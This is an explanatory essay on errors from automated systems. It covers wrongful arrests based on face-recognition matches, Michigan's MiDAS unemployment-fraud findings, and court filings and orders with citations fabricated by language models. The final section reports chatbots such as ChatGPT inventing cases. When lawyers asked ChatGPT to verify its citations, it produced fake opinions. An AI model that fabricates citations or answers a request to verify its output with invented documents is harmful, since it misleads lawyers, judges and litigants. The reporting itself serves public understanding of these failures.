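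Dillon was a commercial crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. When the investigator called, he denied being the man, said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He recalls the investigator answering, "I'm convinced it's you."

In January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager a line-up containing Dillon's picture. The manager wrote that she was "100%" sure he was the man. She hadn't seen or heard all of the man's dealings with the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer, which made her a better witness than someone who had glimpsed a stranger. But her knowing the man as a regular should also have raised doubts about her choice, because Dillon lived 300 miles away and was unlikely to be one. No one showed the line-up to the girl.

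The investigator sought one piece of independent evidence, the licence-plate records for Dillon's two vehicles. No reader in the county had recorded either vehicle from the day before the incident to the day after. Dillon could have travelled in another car or missed the readers, but together with his address, his denial and his scar, the lack of sightings was a good reason to investigate further. Dillon's lawyers say the investigator instead did nothing on the case for about six months and then applied for a warrant.

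### What the judge sees

Before approving an arrest warrant in the United States, a judge must find probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime. The judge normally relies on the officer's sworn account and doesn't interview witnesses or watch the footage. Anne Arundel County police in Maryland cite this review as a safeguard in a statement to the Washington Post, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*. The review can work as a safeguard only if the officer gives the judge the evidence both for and against the match.

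Dillon's lawyers allege that the application included the 93% figure but left out the licence-plate search, his denial, his address, the manager's description of a regular customer and the poor quality of the pictures. It did include the manager's identification of the same man the face search had picked, as if the two findings were independent.

| Step in Dillon's case | What it seemed to add | What it depended on |
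|---|---|---|
| Face search | A "93% match" | A similarity score from a poor picture |
| Line-up | A witness who was "100%" sure | A photograph that the search had selected |
| Warrant application | Two identifications that agreed | The same search result, counted twice |
| Judge's approval | An independent legal check | The officer's account of the other three |

The judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home that month. He spent a night in jail and faced months of prosecution before the state dropped the charges. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the sheriff's office declined to comment on the lawsuit.

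Sometimes the judge doesn't learn about the face search. In 2021 a bank investigator told police in Montgomery County, Maryland, that face recognition had identified Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma as the person who made a series of fraudulent withdrawals. According to police records, the officers didn't disclose the use of face recognition when they sought charges. Two more counties then charged her, and she spent six months in jail before the charges were dropped.

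Williams had earlier convictions for writing bad cheques, which no doubt made her look like a plausible fraudster. But if software searches a collection of mugshots, an arrest record does little to separate the guilty candidate from the innocent ones, because every false candidate it returns will have one too.

### Jason Killinger's driving licence

Most of these detectives could have found contrary evidence by looking for it, but a police officer in Reno, Nevada, was already holding it. In September 2023 a face-recognition system at the Peppermill casino matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence that showed his photograph and a name different from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno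 police* describes what followed.

The officer, who was new to the job, called his sergeant about the conflict between the documents and the match. The sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so they could check his fingerprints. The officer suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department, which issues licences. He had evidently noticed the contrary evidence but explained it away so he could keep believing the match. This is strong automation bias in the terms used by Jovchevski and colleagues.

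Fingerprints would have been good independent evidence, but the sergeant proposed to collect them after the arrest. Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs.

According to press coverage, the software reported a match with 100% certainty, which no face-recognition system can justify. City lawyers have suggested in court filings that police considered the software so reliable that they asked the casino to help identify other suspects. A list of banned guests is much smaller than a state's collection of licence photographs, but a casino searches it again for every visitor. If 10,000 visitors a day pass the cameras and the list has 1,000 names, the software makes 10 million comparisons a day. At one false match per million comparisons, it would wrongly match ten visitors a day.

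In January 2026 the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened and that a match like this needed corroboration, but there was none. He also said that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and that he may have made hundreds of such arrests himself. The casino has settled with Killinger. In March a judge allowed him to add the city to his lawsuit over its poor training of police.

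### The ruling in *Osorio v. Kilmer*

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on whether police may base an arrest on a face match alone. The fullest account of the opinion is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, published by the Spanish-language legal news site Diario Judicial. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused, and the cameras recorded the man's unobstructed face.

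A Florence detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the footage through a face search. It returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a picture from a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons not on record, that the profile was Osorio's. Images in the court file show two Black men with facial hair whose heads, features, haircuts and skin tones differ. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that the men matched.

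Police arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in Florida on 9 January 2025, though another report puts the arrest in 2024. He was in custody until 24 January, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. A valid-looking warrant normally defeats such a claim, unless the officer obtained it by knowingly or recklessly misleading the judge about something that mattered. Judge S. Chad Meredith found that Osorio's allegations, if true, met this standard. Kilmer's statement linked Osorio to the man in the bank only by referring to investigative tools and matching photographs. The rest described the crime. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith's conclusion that the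 Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had prohibited relying on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that earlier rulings against unreliable evidence and reckless statements were enough to establish the right, and that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem even without them. Meredith imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by and then tells a judge that he used investigative tools. Meredith wrote that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but that trusting either without question is much the same in principle.

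Kilmer relied on an earlier case in which an officer had failed to verify information from an FBI file. Meredith saw an important difference between trusting the FBI's work unchecked and trusting an AI result unchecked, so he treated the match as a tip from a source that had not earned a court's confidence.

For this ruling, Meredith had to assume that Osorio's version was true, and Kilmer could still win immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

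A line-up can change the legal result. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search led them to put her picture in a line-up and the victim chose it. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a judge found her arrest troubling but dismissed her suit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The victim's choice was far stronger evidence than Kilmer is said to have had. But if courts accept a line-up based on the match as corroboration, police can meet the requirement for corroboration with evidence that the match has biased.

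### Fifteen known cases

By July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face-recognition results. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the false match from a photo line-up.

The true number is almost certainly higher. A person can report such an arrest only after learning that face recognition played a part, and Williams didn't learn this for years. The public first heard of her 2021 arrest in April 2026, after the time limit for a lawsuit had passed. A 2021 arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. Some people may have pleaded guilty or accepted a dismissal without finding out. The count also covers only incorrect results, so it presumably excludes Nick, whom the software seems to have matched correctly.

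The count can't show how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, because the total number of searches is unknown. At least 196 agencies could use FACES alone in 2022. The fifteen errors could be a tiny share of the arrests that began with a search, or there could be many more that haven't been identified.

### The case for using matches as leads

Police defend face recognition as a way to find suspects to investigate. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called it "just one tool in a large toolbox" when defending the arrest of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man it had wrongly accused of stealing a car. The office added that the victim had picked him from a line-up. Similarly, the Kentucky League of Cities says in a policy text that a face search can generate leads but doesn't by itself establish probable cause.

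The argument is sound for leads. A search that reduces 10 million people to 11 saves the police a great deal of work, even though ten of the 11 are innocent. In Dillon's case, the investigator had already looked through booking photographs and the county's register of sex offenders and found nobody. A detective can reasonably spend an hour checking a name that has a 9% chance of being right, but it is a mistake to arrest someone on that chance.

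Checking would also have taken little effort in most of these cases. Lipps was cleared by bank records, and Osorio and Richardson by evidence that they had been at work in another state. Police could have looked for the same evidence before the arrests. Not every innocent person has such an alibi, though, and detectives may need a court order to get bank records.

Some departments already had rules that required this kind of checking.

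| Department | Rule on face matches at the time | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo | No exclusive reliance on a match, according to Lipps | Declined to pursue a warrant, according to Lipps |
| Fargo | No written policy | Obtained a warrant for Lipps |
| Jacksonville Beach | "Strictly investigative leads" | Obtained a warrant with the match and a line-up |
| Florence | No probable cause without further investigation | Obtained a warrant with no other evidence, according to Osorio |
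| Reno | No policy | Arrested Killinger on a casino's match |

The rules in Florence and Jacksonville Beach failed to prevent the arrests, but the table includes these departments because something went wrong there. When officers check a match and drop it, there is usually no arrest, lawsuit or newspaper story. The cases therefore show that officers can ignore a rule or satisfy it only on paper, but not how often they do. To measure compliance, a department would have to record every search, the candidates it returned and the other evidence officers had before each arrest.

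The wording of a rule probably also matters. The Jacksonville Beach order requires officers to determine a person's identity for themselves. According to the ACLU, however, it doesn't specify what evidence they need, how to assess a probe image, how to build a line-up after a face search or what to tell a judge. An officer who compares the two faces and feels convinced could believe he has complied. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet uses stricter wording, which requires the investigator to establish through "other corroborating evidence" that the person found is the perpetrator.

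Detroit no longer permits arrests based on a line-up generated from a face search. Indiana has a similar prohibition, and at least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police use of the technology altogether. The Fargo Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), is dated the day after Zibolski's apology and covers the use of face recognition to develop investigative leads. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

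## Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, 2013–2015

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud in less than two years. It applied fixed rules chosen by the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency and did not learn from data as current AI does. In *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." The case is relevant here because the state later re-examined both the fraud findings the system had made alone and those it had passed to an investigator.

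### From a wage record to a finding of fraud

Under Michigan law, unemployment fraud requires that a claimant received too much money and that an intentional false statement or omission caused the overpayment. MiDAS had some evidence of overpayment but no way to establish that such a statement or omission had caused it.

The same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes the process. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the weeks in which people had drawn benefits. The agency asked employers to list the pay for each week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks.

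Judge Batchelder's partial dissent from a later appeal ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, as published by FindLaw, gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS spreads that income evenly over the quarter, at $100 a week, so her honest January claim looks false. Cases could also begin when a former employer objected, for instance by saying that the claimant had quit and so did not qualify.

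MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, none of which was that the claimant had met the conditions for benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or reported for them, received a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied giving false information. The form did not explain what the agency suspected or warn that the agency would treat a failure to reply as fraud.

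Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they missed the deadline, the rules required a finding that they had intentionally misled the agency. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so many of the people it contacted had long stopped claiming benefits. Some received only a generic email telling them to check an account they no longer used. Others had moved, and the agency kept writing to their old addresses even after its letters were returned. The US Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings it examined resulted from a missing reply.

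A missing reply to the questionnaire showed only that the agency had not received one. The record was the same whether a guilty person had ignored the questionnaire or an innocent person had never seen it.

### What the staff added

Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state acknowledged that no human double-checked the computer's conclusions. However, people did review some cases. The claimants in the *Cahoo* lawsuit first alleged that the agency hardly ever used human review, but later argued that the review was cursory.

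Employees could perform any stage except producing the questionnaire. Some of this work was clerical, such as clicking on a screen to record that no reply had arrived. When employees decided whether a claimant had committed fraud, they used the same rules as MiDAS, which treated a missing reply as fraud. An employee checking the same facts would therefore repeat any error in those rules.

The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. CSG proposed partial automation, in which MiDAS would recommend decisions and an examiner would review them. An examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. Allegheny County similarly made it harder for screeners to override its tool's "mandatory" label.

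It was often unclear whether a person had made a decision at all. MiDAS labelled each stage of a case with the name of the employee who completed it, or with the word "batch" if the system completed it. One employee swore that she had decided claimant Hyon Pak's case. The log shows that an employee entered his old answers and opened the case, and that about four hours later "batch" moved it from awaiting a decision to closed. Another agency witness attributed findings against Kristen Mendyk to an examiner, although "batch" had completed the final stages within seconds, outside office hours.

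### What the state's re-examination found

The best-known figure, 93%, is the share of cases in which the agency found no fraud in the part of its re-examination completed in 2016. It reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published a fuller count in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

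| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic findings reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All findings resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% figure is the better estimate for the automatic findings because it covers every one that the claimant had not appealed. If the 22,427 earlier cases are among the 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest. Across both kinds of finding, it reversed about 44,000 of 62,784, or 70%.

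Accounts of the total also differ, partly because some give the number of people and others the number of cases. The district court refers to 67,740 individuals, but that is probably the number of cases. The state reviewed 62,784 cases and had already resolved another 4,955 through appeals, for a total of 67,739, and it says that these cases involved 49,910 people.

The definition of "automatic" matters even more. According to the district court, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud determinations might have resulted from what an earlier group of claimants called auto-adjudication. In the August 2017 count, the computer had resolved 64% of the reviewed cases. Hyon Pak's case could be classed as automatic or not, depending on whether opening a file counts as human involvement.

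A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They should not have faced the fraud penalty, even if they owed some of the money back. Because examiners overturned every finding based on a missing reply, they probably also overturned findings against some people who had committed fraud.

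### What the gap can and cannot show

The state re-examined only findings of fraud. If an investigator looked into a suspicion and dropped it, there was no finding to re-examine. The figures therefore leave out the false suspicions that investigators caught and can't show what share they caught, so the drop from 85% to 44% doesn't measure the benefit of human review.

Investigators could have the same share of wrong findings with very different catch rates, depending on the mix of cases they received, as two invented examples show. Suppose they received 100 cases with the same mix as the automatic findings, 15 sound and 85 unsound. If they upheld all 15 sound cases and 12 of the unsound ones, 12 of their 27 findings (44%) would be wrong, but they would have caught 86% of the unsound cases. Now suppose MiDAS sent them stronger cases, of which only 44 in 100 were unsound, and they approved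 every one. Again 44% of their findings would be wrong, but they would have caught none of the unsound cases.

The published totals are consistent with either example. The rule on missing replies probably also widened the gap, because it required examiners to reverse a type of finding that was especially common among the automatic cases.

The 44% is more informative on its own than in a comparison. It means nearly half of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator, and that the claimant hadn't appealed, were overturned on review. According to an interim report from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that had some staff involvement by May 2017 and reversed 6,872 of them.

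In 72% of these reversals, or about a third of all the staff-involved cases reviewed by then, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Checking an averaged wage required the employer's weekly payroll, which the agency often had trouble getting even during the re-examination. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it used information that had arrived after the original decision.

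Reading the original file more carefully would have revealed few of these errors. Unlike Allegheny County's screeners, an investigator in Michigan might have only the averaged wages and an unanswered questionnaire.

Knowing how MiDAS produced its figures would still have helped. One claimant, Khadija Cole, had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. A salaried job could produce the same pattern, but an investigator who knew that MiDAS averaged earnings would have had a reason to ask for the payroll before accusing her of fraud.

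### How a finding became a debt

Patti Jo Cahoo drew benefits from January to June 2013. Her former employer claimed that she had quit, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and sent her an email with instructions to check it. She did not reply, and on 27 May 2015 the agency issued a finding of fraud on that basis.

The agency demanded the $7,095 it said it had overpaid her and added a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. The total of $35,475 accrued interest at 1% a month, or about $355 in the first month. Batchelder cites testimony that the fourfold penalty was the highest of any US state, and that most states charged 10% to 15%.

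Cahoo had 30 days to appeal. She says she did not know about the finding until months later, but her testimony suggests she had some notice. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread, and someone opened her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while considering bankruptcy. A lender reading that report would have seen a large unpaid debt to the state, with no easy way to learn that it was based on an unanswered form.

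After the 30 days, the agency treated a finding as settled. Debra Singleton ran the unit that collected overpayments. According to the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, her unit was not responsible for whether a finding was right or how much a claimant owed, and she had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers with questions about a finding or an appeal to hang up and call customer service. Batchelder cites a state audit that found more than 90% of calls to the number on the agency's fraud notices went unanswered.

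Appealing in time did not always stop collection. Grant Bauserman received notices in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and protested before the deadline. The agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, but the hearing office sent it back. In June 2015, the agency took his tax refund before anyone had decided his protest or assessed the independent evidence he had sent. When the agency eventually examined that evidence, it concluded that he had been eligible for his benefits and had concealed nothing. It declared the findings "null and void" on 30 September 2015 and returned his money.

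FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. According to Batchelder, people who reached a hearing had no agency records showing what they had to disprove, because MiDAS was not accessible there and there were no paper copies. The agency began sending its reasons to the judges privately, and when some judges objected, it removed those judges from fraud appeals.

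If a tax refund did not cover the debt, the agency sent the claimant a letter before taking part of their wages. The claimant could negotiate a payment plan, but the negotiations did not cover whether the finding was right. Between May 2014 and July 2016 the agency took $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk's refunds and wages. It had sent the fraud notices to an address she had left. She later conceded that she had misreported her wages by mistake, so her case is not a clear example of a wrong accusation.

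Bankruptcy cases involved lawyers and a judge, but they started from the agency's fraud finding. Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in September 2016. The agency's bankruptcy unit sent files like hers to the state attorney general's office, which decided whether to contest canceling the debt. The unit's manager had no training in assessing fraud, and her staff assembled the files without reviewing the documents or checking whether the finding was valid.

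On 4 January 2017, the agency asked the bankruptcy court not to discharge Cahoo's debt, alleging that she had committed fraud. About a month later, it re-examined the case and overturned the fraud finding, and the two sides dropped the dispute.

Mendyk and Cole, who were also in bankruptcy, signed court-approved agreements in 2017 admitting fraud. Mendyk agreed to pay $6,793.70. The agency had reconsidered her case in October 2016, but the letter informing her came back undelivered. People in bankruptcy may have other reasons to settle, and an admission made after years of collection is weaker evidence of what someone intended when claiming benefits. Anyone who later read her file, however, could take the admission for strong independent evidence.

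### How the errors came to light

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the rules for finding fraud, although it is unclear which director he told. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said she turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

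By then claimants had sued the agency, in April 2015, and the Department of Labor was reviewing its practices. In September a department official told Moffett-Massey that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. In November the department formally reported that the agency had broken federal law, including by finding intent without having a staff member assess it and by relying on estimated wages.

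Local reporters covered the false accusations for about a year before the state auditor's second report on MiDAS, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The audit found the agency needed to do more to obtain and consider supporting information before accusing people. The 93% figure became public in December 2016, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Congressman Sander Levin responded by calling for a review of all the automatic cases. The agency settled the 2015 lawsuit in February 2017 by agreeing to re-examine its findings, and by August it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

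Tens of thousands of fraud findings, most of them against people who had not replied, should have led managers to investigate earlier whether the questionnaires were arriving. But the agency was also receiving money from its mistakes. Batchelder notes that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS, though not all of that necessarily came from wrong findings.

### What the courts decided

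Bauserman and other claimants sued the state for damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court voted four to three to let their case proceed, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. It held that people can seek money from the state for a violation of their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The court found that the right to appeal a benefits decision was not an adequate remedy for seizing property without a fair process. It decided that the allegations, if proved, would justify damages, but it did not rule on how the agency had treated each claimant.

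The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General announced final approval in January 2024 (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). That averages less than $7,000 each before legal fees. Many more people had been falsely accused, but the settlement covered only those whom the state had forced to pay, or whose refunds it had taken, without giving them a chance to present their evidence (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023).

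The federal lawsuit that Cahoo brought with four other claimants was less successful. In 2020 the district court found strong evidence that the procedures built into MiDAS had been unfair, but refused to let the five represent everyone affected, because people had experienced different faults and different amounts of human involvement. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that qualified immunity protected Moffett-Massey and Geskey from the suit. Claims against two contractors were still pending at the time.

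The appeals judges agreed that MiDAS was hard to defend as policy, and the majority wrote that it makes no sense to let a computer program make findings about a person's intent. They disagreed about the later steps. The majority saw a fraud finding as an internal warning that took nothing from the claimant until months or years later, after notices and several chances to appeal. No earlier case had clearly established that this process was inadequate. Batchelder argued that the harm occurred when the agency declared someone guilty and imposed the penalty, so only the steps before that point could count as a fair hearing, and the questionnaire was the only one.

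The majority gives weight to safeguards that claimants could not always rely on. An appeal can stop an error only if the claimant learns of it in time, can find out what the accusation is, and gets an answer before the agency takes the money.

The agency says that since August 2015 only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud. Michigan also passed a law forbidding fraud determinations based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The law would clearly have ruled out many of the automatic findings, but it is less clear whether it would have prevented the thousands of wrong findings that had gone to an investigator. If an employee's approval counts as a further basis, even when the employee has not obtained payroll records or spoken to anyone, the agency could satisfy the law and still make the same mistakes.

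## Fabricated case citations that reached court orders

Michigan's investigators often couldn't get the payroll records that would have shown a fraud finding to be wrong. Checking whether a court case exists is much easier, because anyone with access to a legal database can look it up in a minute or two. Yet lawyers and judges have signed documents citing cases that don't exist, often because a language model made up the citations and nobody checked them.

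### Why an invented citation looks real

In 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The citation gives the location "503 F.2d 422", which means page 422 of volume 503 of the Federal Reporter's second series, where a reader can check it. It also names the Fourth Circuit and the year 1974. The court matches the city, since the Fourth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Virginia, where Norfolk is, and four nearby states.

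A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. It learns from real citations in its training text which names, courts, volumes and years tend to go together. Its prediction is usually correct for a famous case, because the training text repeats that citation often. For a narrow legal point that few decisions address, it can still produce a likely name, court, volume and year, but predicting likely text doesn't by itself involve checking that they belong to a single real case.

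In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the French lawyer Damien Charlotin points out that citations are easy to fake because they all follow the same format. He adds that no lawyer knows every past case, so a lawyer has to look a case up to know whether it exists. Experience protects lawyers less here than it protected the radiologists and physicians in the medical experiments, because even a lawyer with 30 years in practice has never heard of most real cases.

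Parts of an invented citation can be genuine. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) lists the false citations in a Georgia divorce dispute. One was *Miller v. Miller*, supposedly a 2010 decision, for which the lawyer gave locations in two series of law reports. The first doesn't match any such case. The second leads to a real 2010 decision involving someone called Miller, but it is a criminal appeal unrelated to divorce. Another invented case, *Reynolds v. Reynolds*, has the same name as a real one that the other side relied on.

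### Four chances to look it up

A false citation in a lawyer's brief should have to get past four people. The lawyer should read every case before citing it. The opposing lawyer has the strongest motive to find a mistake. The judge's law clerks, who research and draft for the judge, should check the authorities on both sides, and the judge is responsible for whatever the court issues.

If each of the four reviewers looked up a random half of the citations, about 6% of invented cases would get past all of them. More will get through if each reviewer relies on the others to check, or looks up only the citations that seem odd, because an invented case seems no odder to the clerk than it did to the lawyer.

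Some lawyers have tried to check an AI's citations by asking the AI. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, describes it in detail. The lawyers suing the airline had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the judge and the airline questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

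In a similar case in 2026, a Louisiana lawyer filed a brief written with the chatbot Claude without reading the final version, according to The Straits Times. His law clerk had found false quotations in the first draft. That should have made the lawyer doubt the whole brief, but he only asked Claude to correct the errors. The judge, Jerry Edwards Jr., found seven quotations that earlier courts had not written or that the brief misrepresented.

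### The Georgia order

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce from Nimat Shahid in April 2022. He notified her by publication, which allows a public notice to replace personal delivery when a diligent search fails to find the other spouse. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid, who said she had moved to Texas after they separated, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam hadn't searched properly for her.

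Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court held a hearing and refused to reopen the case, in an order that relied on two of the seven. Anyone who had looked up any one of the citations before the judge signed the order would have discovered the problem.

Shahid pointed out the two invented cases when she appealed. Lynch's brief didn't respond to this, and 11 of its 15 citations were bogus. Seven of the cases don't seem to exist, and the other four are real but don't relate to the points they were cited for. Lynch also asked the appeals court to make Shahid pay her client's legal fees, citing an invented case for a rule that is the opposite of Georgia law.

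The court cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed, payable to Shahid. Judge Watkins made no finding about who or what had put the fictitious cases in the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief. He noted that the share of bogus citations was consistent with a study in which general-purpose language models gave false answers to at least 75% of questions about a court's main ruling. The invented cases themselves are better evidence of AI use than this similarity, which is weak evidence because wrong answers to questions needn't occur at the same rate as false citations in a brief.

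### How a signature changes a citation

Watkins writes that the order "purports to have been prepared" by Lynch. In many American courts, judges ask the winning lawyer to draft the order for them to sign. This saves the judge time, and the lawyer has good reason to get the paperwork done. But the lawyer will naturally copy the arguments and authorities from the winning brief.

Readers of a brief know that its citations come from someone who is paid to win. Once a judge signs an order containing the same text, that text becomes the court's own statement of the law, even if the judge did not check it. A lawyer in another dispute who reads the order would reasonably suppose that the judge or a clerk had read the cases, and has no easy way to see that the winning side wrote the text.

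An error is also harder to undo once it is in a court order, because appeals courts presume that the trial court followed the law. Nobody had supplied a transcript of Shahid's hearing, and without one, a Georgia appeals court normally can't review how the trial judge assessed the evidence. Lynch's brief relied on that rule. Shahid overcame the presumption because the false citations were visible in the order itself. If Lynch had drafted an order with the same weak reasoning but no citations, it might have been much harder for Shahid to get it overturned.

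Even then, she first had to persuade the appeals court to hear her case, which it was free to refuse. The court has said only that she should get another hearing, not that she was right about the divorce.

### Two federal judges explain their mistakes

On the day of the Georgia ruling, 30 June 2025, the chambers of Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued a faulty opinion in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July. Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists their complaints in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made, attributed quotes to real decisions that didn't contain them, and misstated the outcomes of some cited cases.

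Neals (2025) replied through the office that administers the federal courts. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. Neals's policy prohibited this, but he had communicated it only verbally. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review and a citation-checking tool. Someone had mistakenly placed this early draft on the public docket before any of those checks.

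Wingate (2025), a letter from Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi dated one day later, gives almost the same explanation. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order against a state law on diversity programmes in schools and universities. Wingate too blamed the release of an early draft that had not gone through review and citation checks. Both judges called their orders drafts that "should have never been docketed". Several other sentences also match closely, which suggests shared drafting and makes the letters somewhat less useful as independent accounts.

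If the explanations are right, the reviewers in both chambers never had a chance to catch the errors. The citation-checking tools could not help either, because someone had to remember to use them. Nothing seems to have stopped an employee from publishing an unreviewed opinion.

The errors in Wingate's first order went beyond bad citations. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who were not involved in the lawsuit, quoted phrases that don't appear in the state law, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. The judge could have caught the wrong plaintiffs without a legal database by comparing the order's first page with the complaint.

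### The correction that kept a false case

The state's lawyers reported the problems two days after the order, and on 23 July 2025 the court replaced it with a corrected version, which cited *Cousins*. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for the case that month and couldn't find it. A legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), drew attention to their finding on 30 July, but the citation stayed in the corrected order.

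Wingate then issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a lawsuit continues. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion, in which Judge Jerry Smith noted that the injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference. A clerk who checked every citation printed in the injunction could therefore have missed *Cousins*, which was in the corrected order.

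The court of appeals had scheduled its hearing for 31 August 2026 (MyJoyOnline, *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*, 2026). The hearing came 13 months after the newspaper's search, and the judges discovered there that the cited case didn't exist (Arrington, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, 2026).

| Ruling | What was false | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed |
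|---|---|---|---|
| Neals's opinion | Quotations and case outcomes | The defendants' lawyers | About three weeks |
| Wingate's first order | Parties, quotations and statements | The state's lawyers | Two days |
| Wingate's corrected order | One case | Reporters, then appeals judges | About a week, then 13 months |

Outsiders found all of these errors, but the table, like the one of police departments, leaves out whatever reviewers caught in time.

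The surviving citation casts doubt on Wingate's explanation. An accidentally published draft can explain the first order, but the court released the second one after learning that the first was full of fabrications. Either nobody looked up the cases in the replacement, or somebody did and missed one. Wingate's letter, written almost three months after the newspaper's report, doesn't mention *Cousins*.

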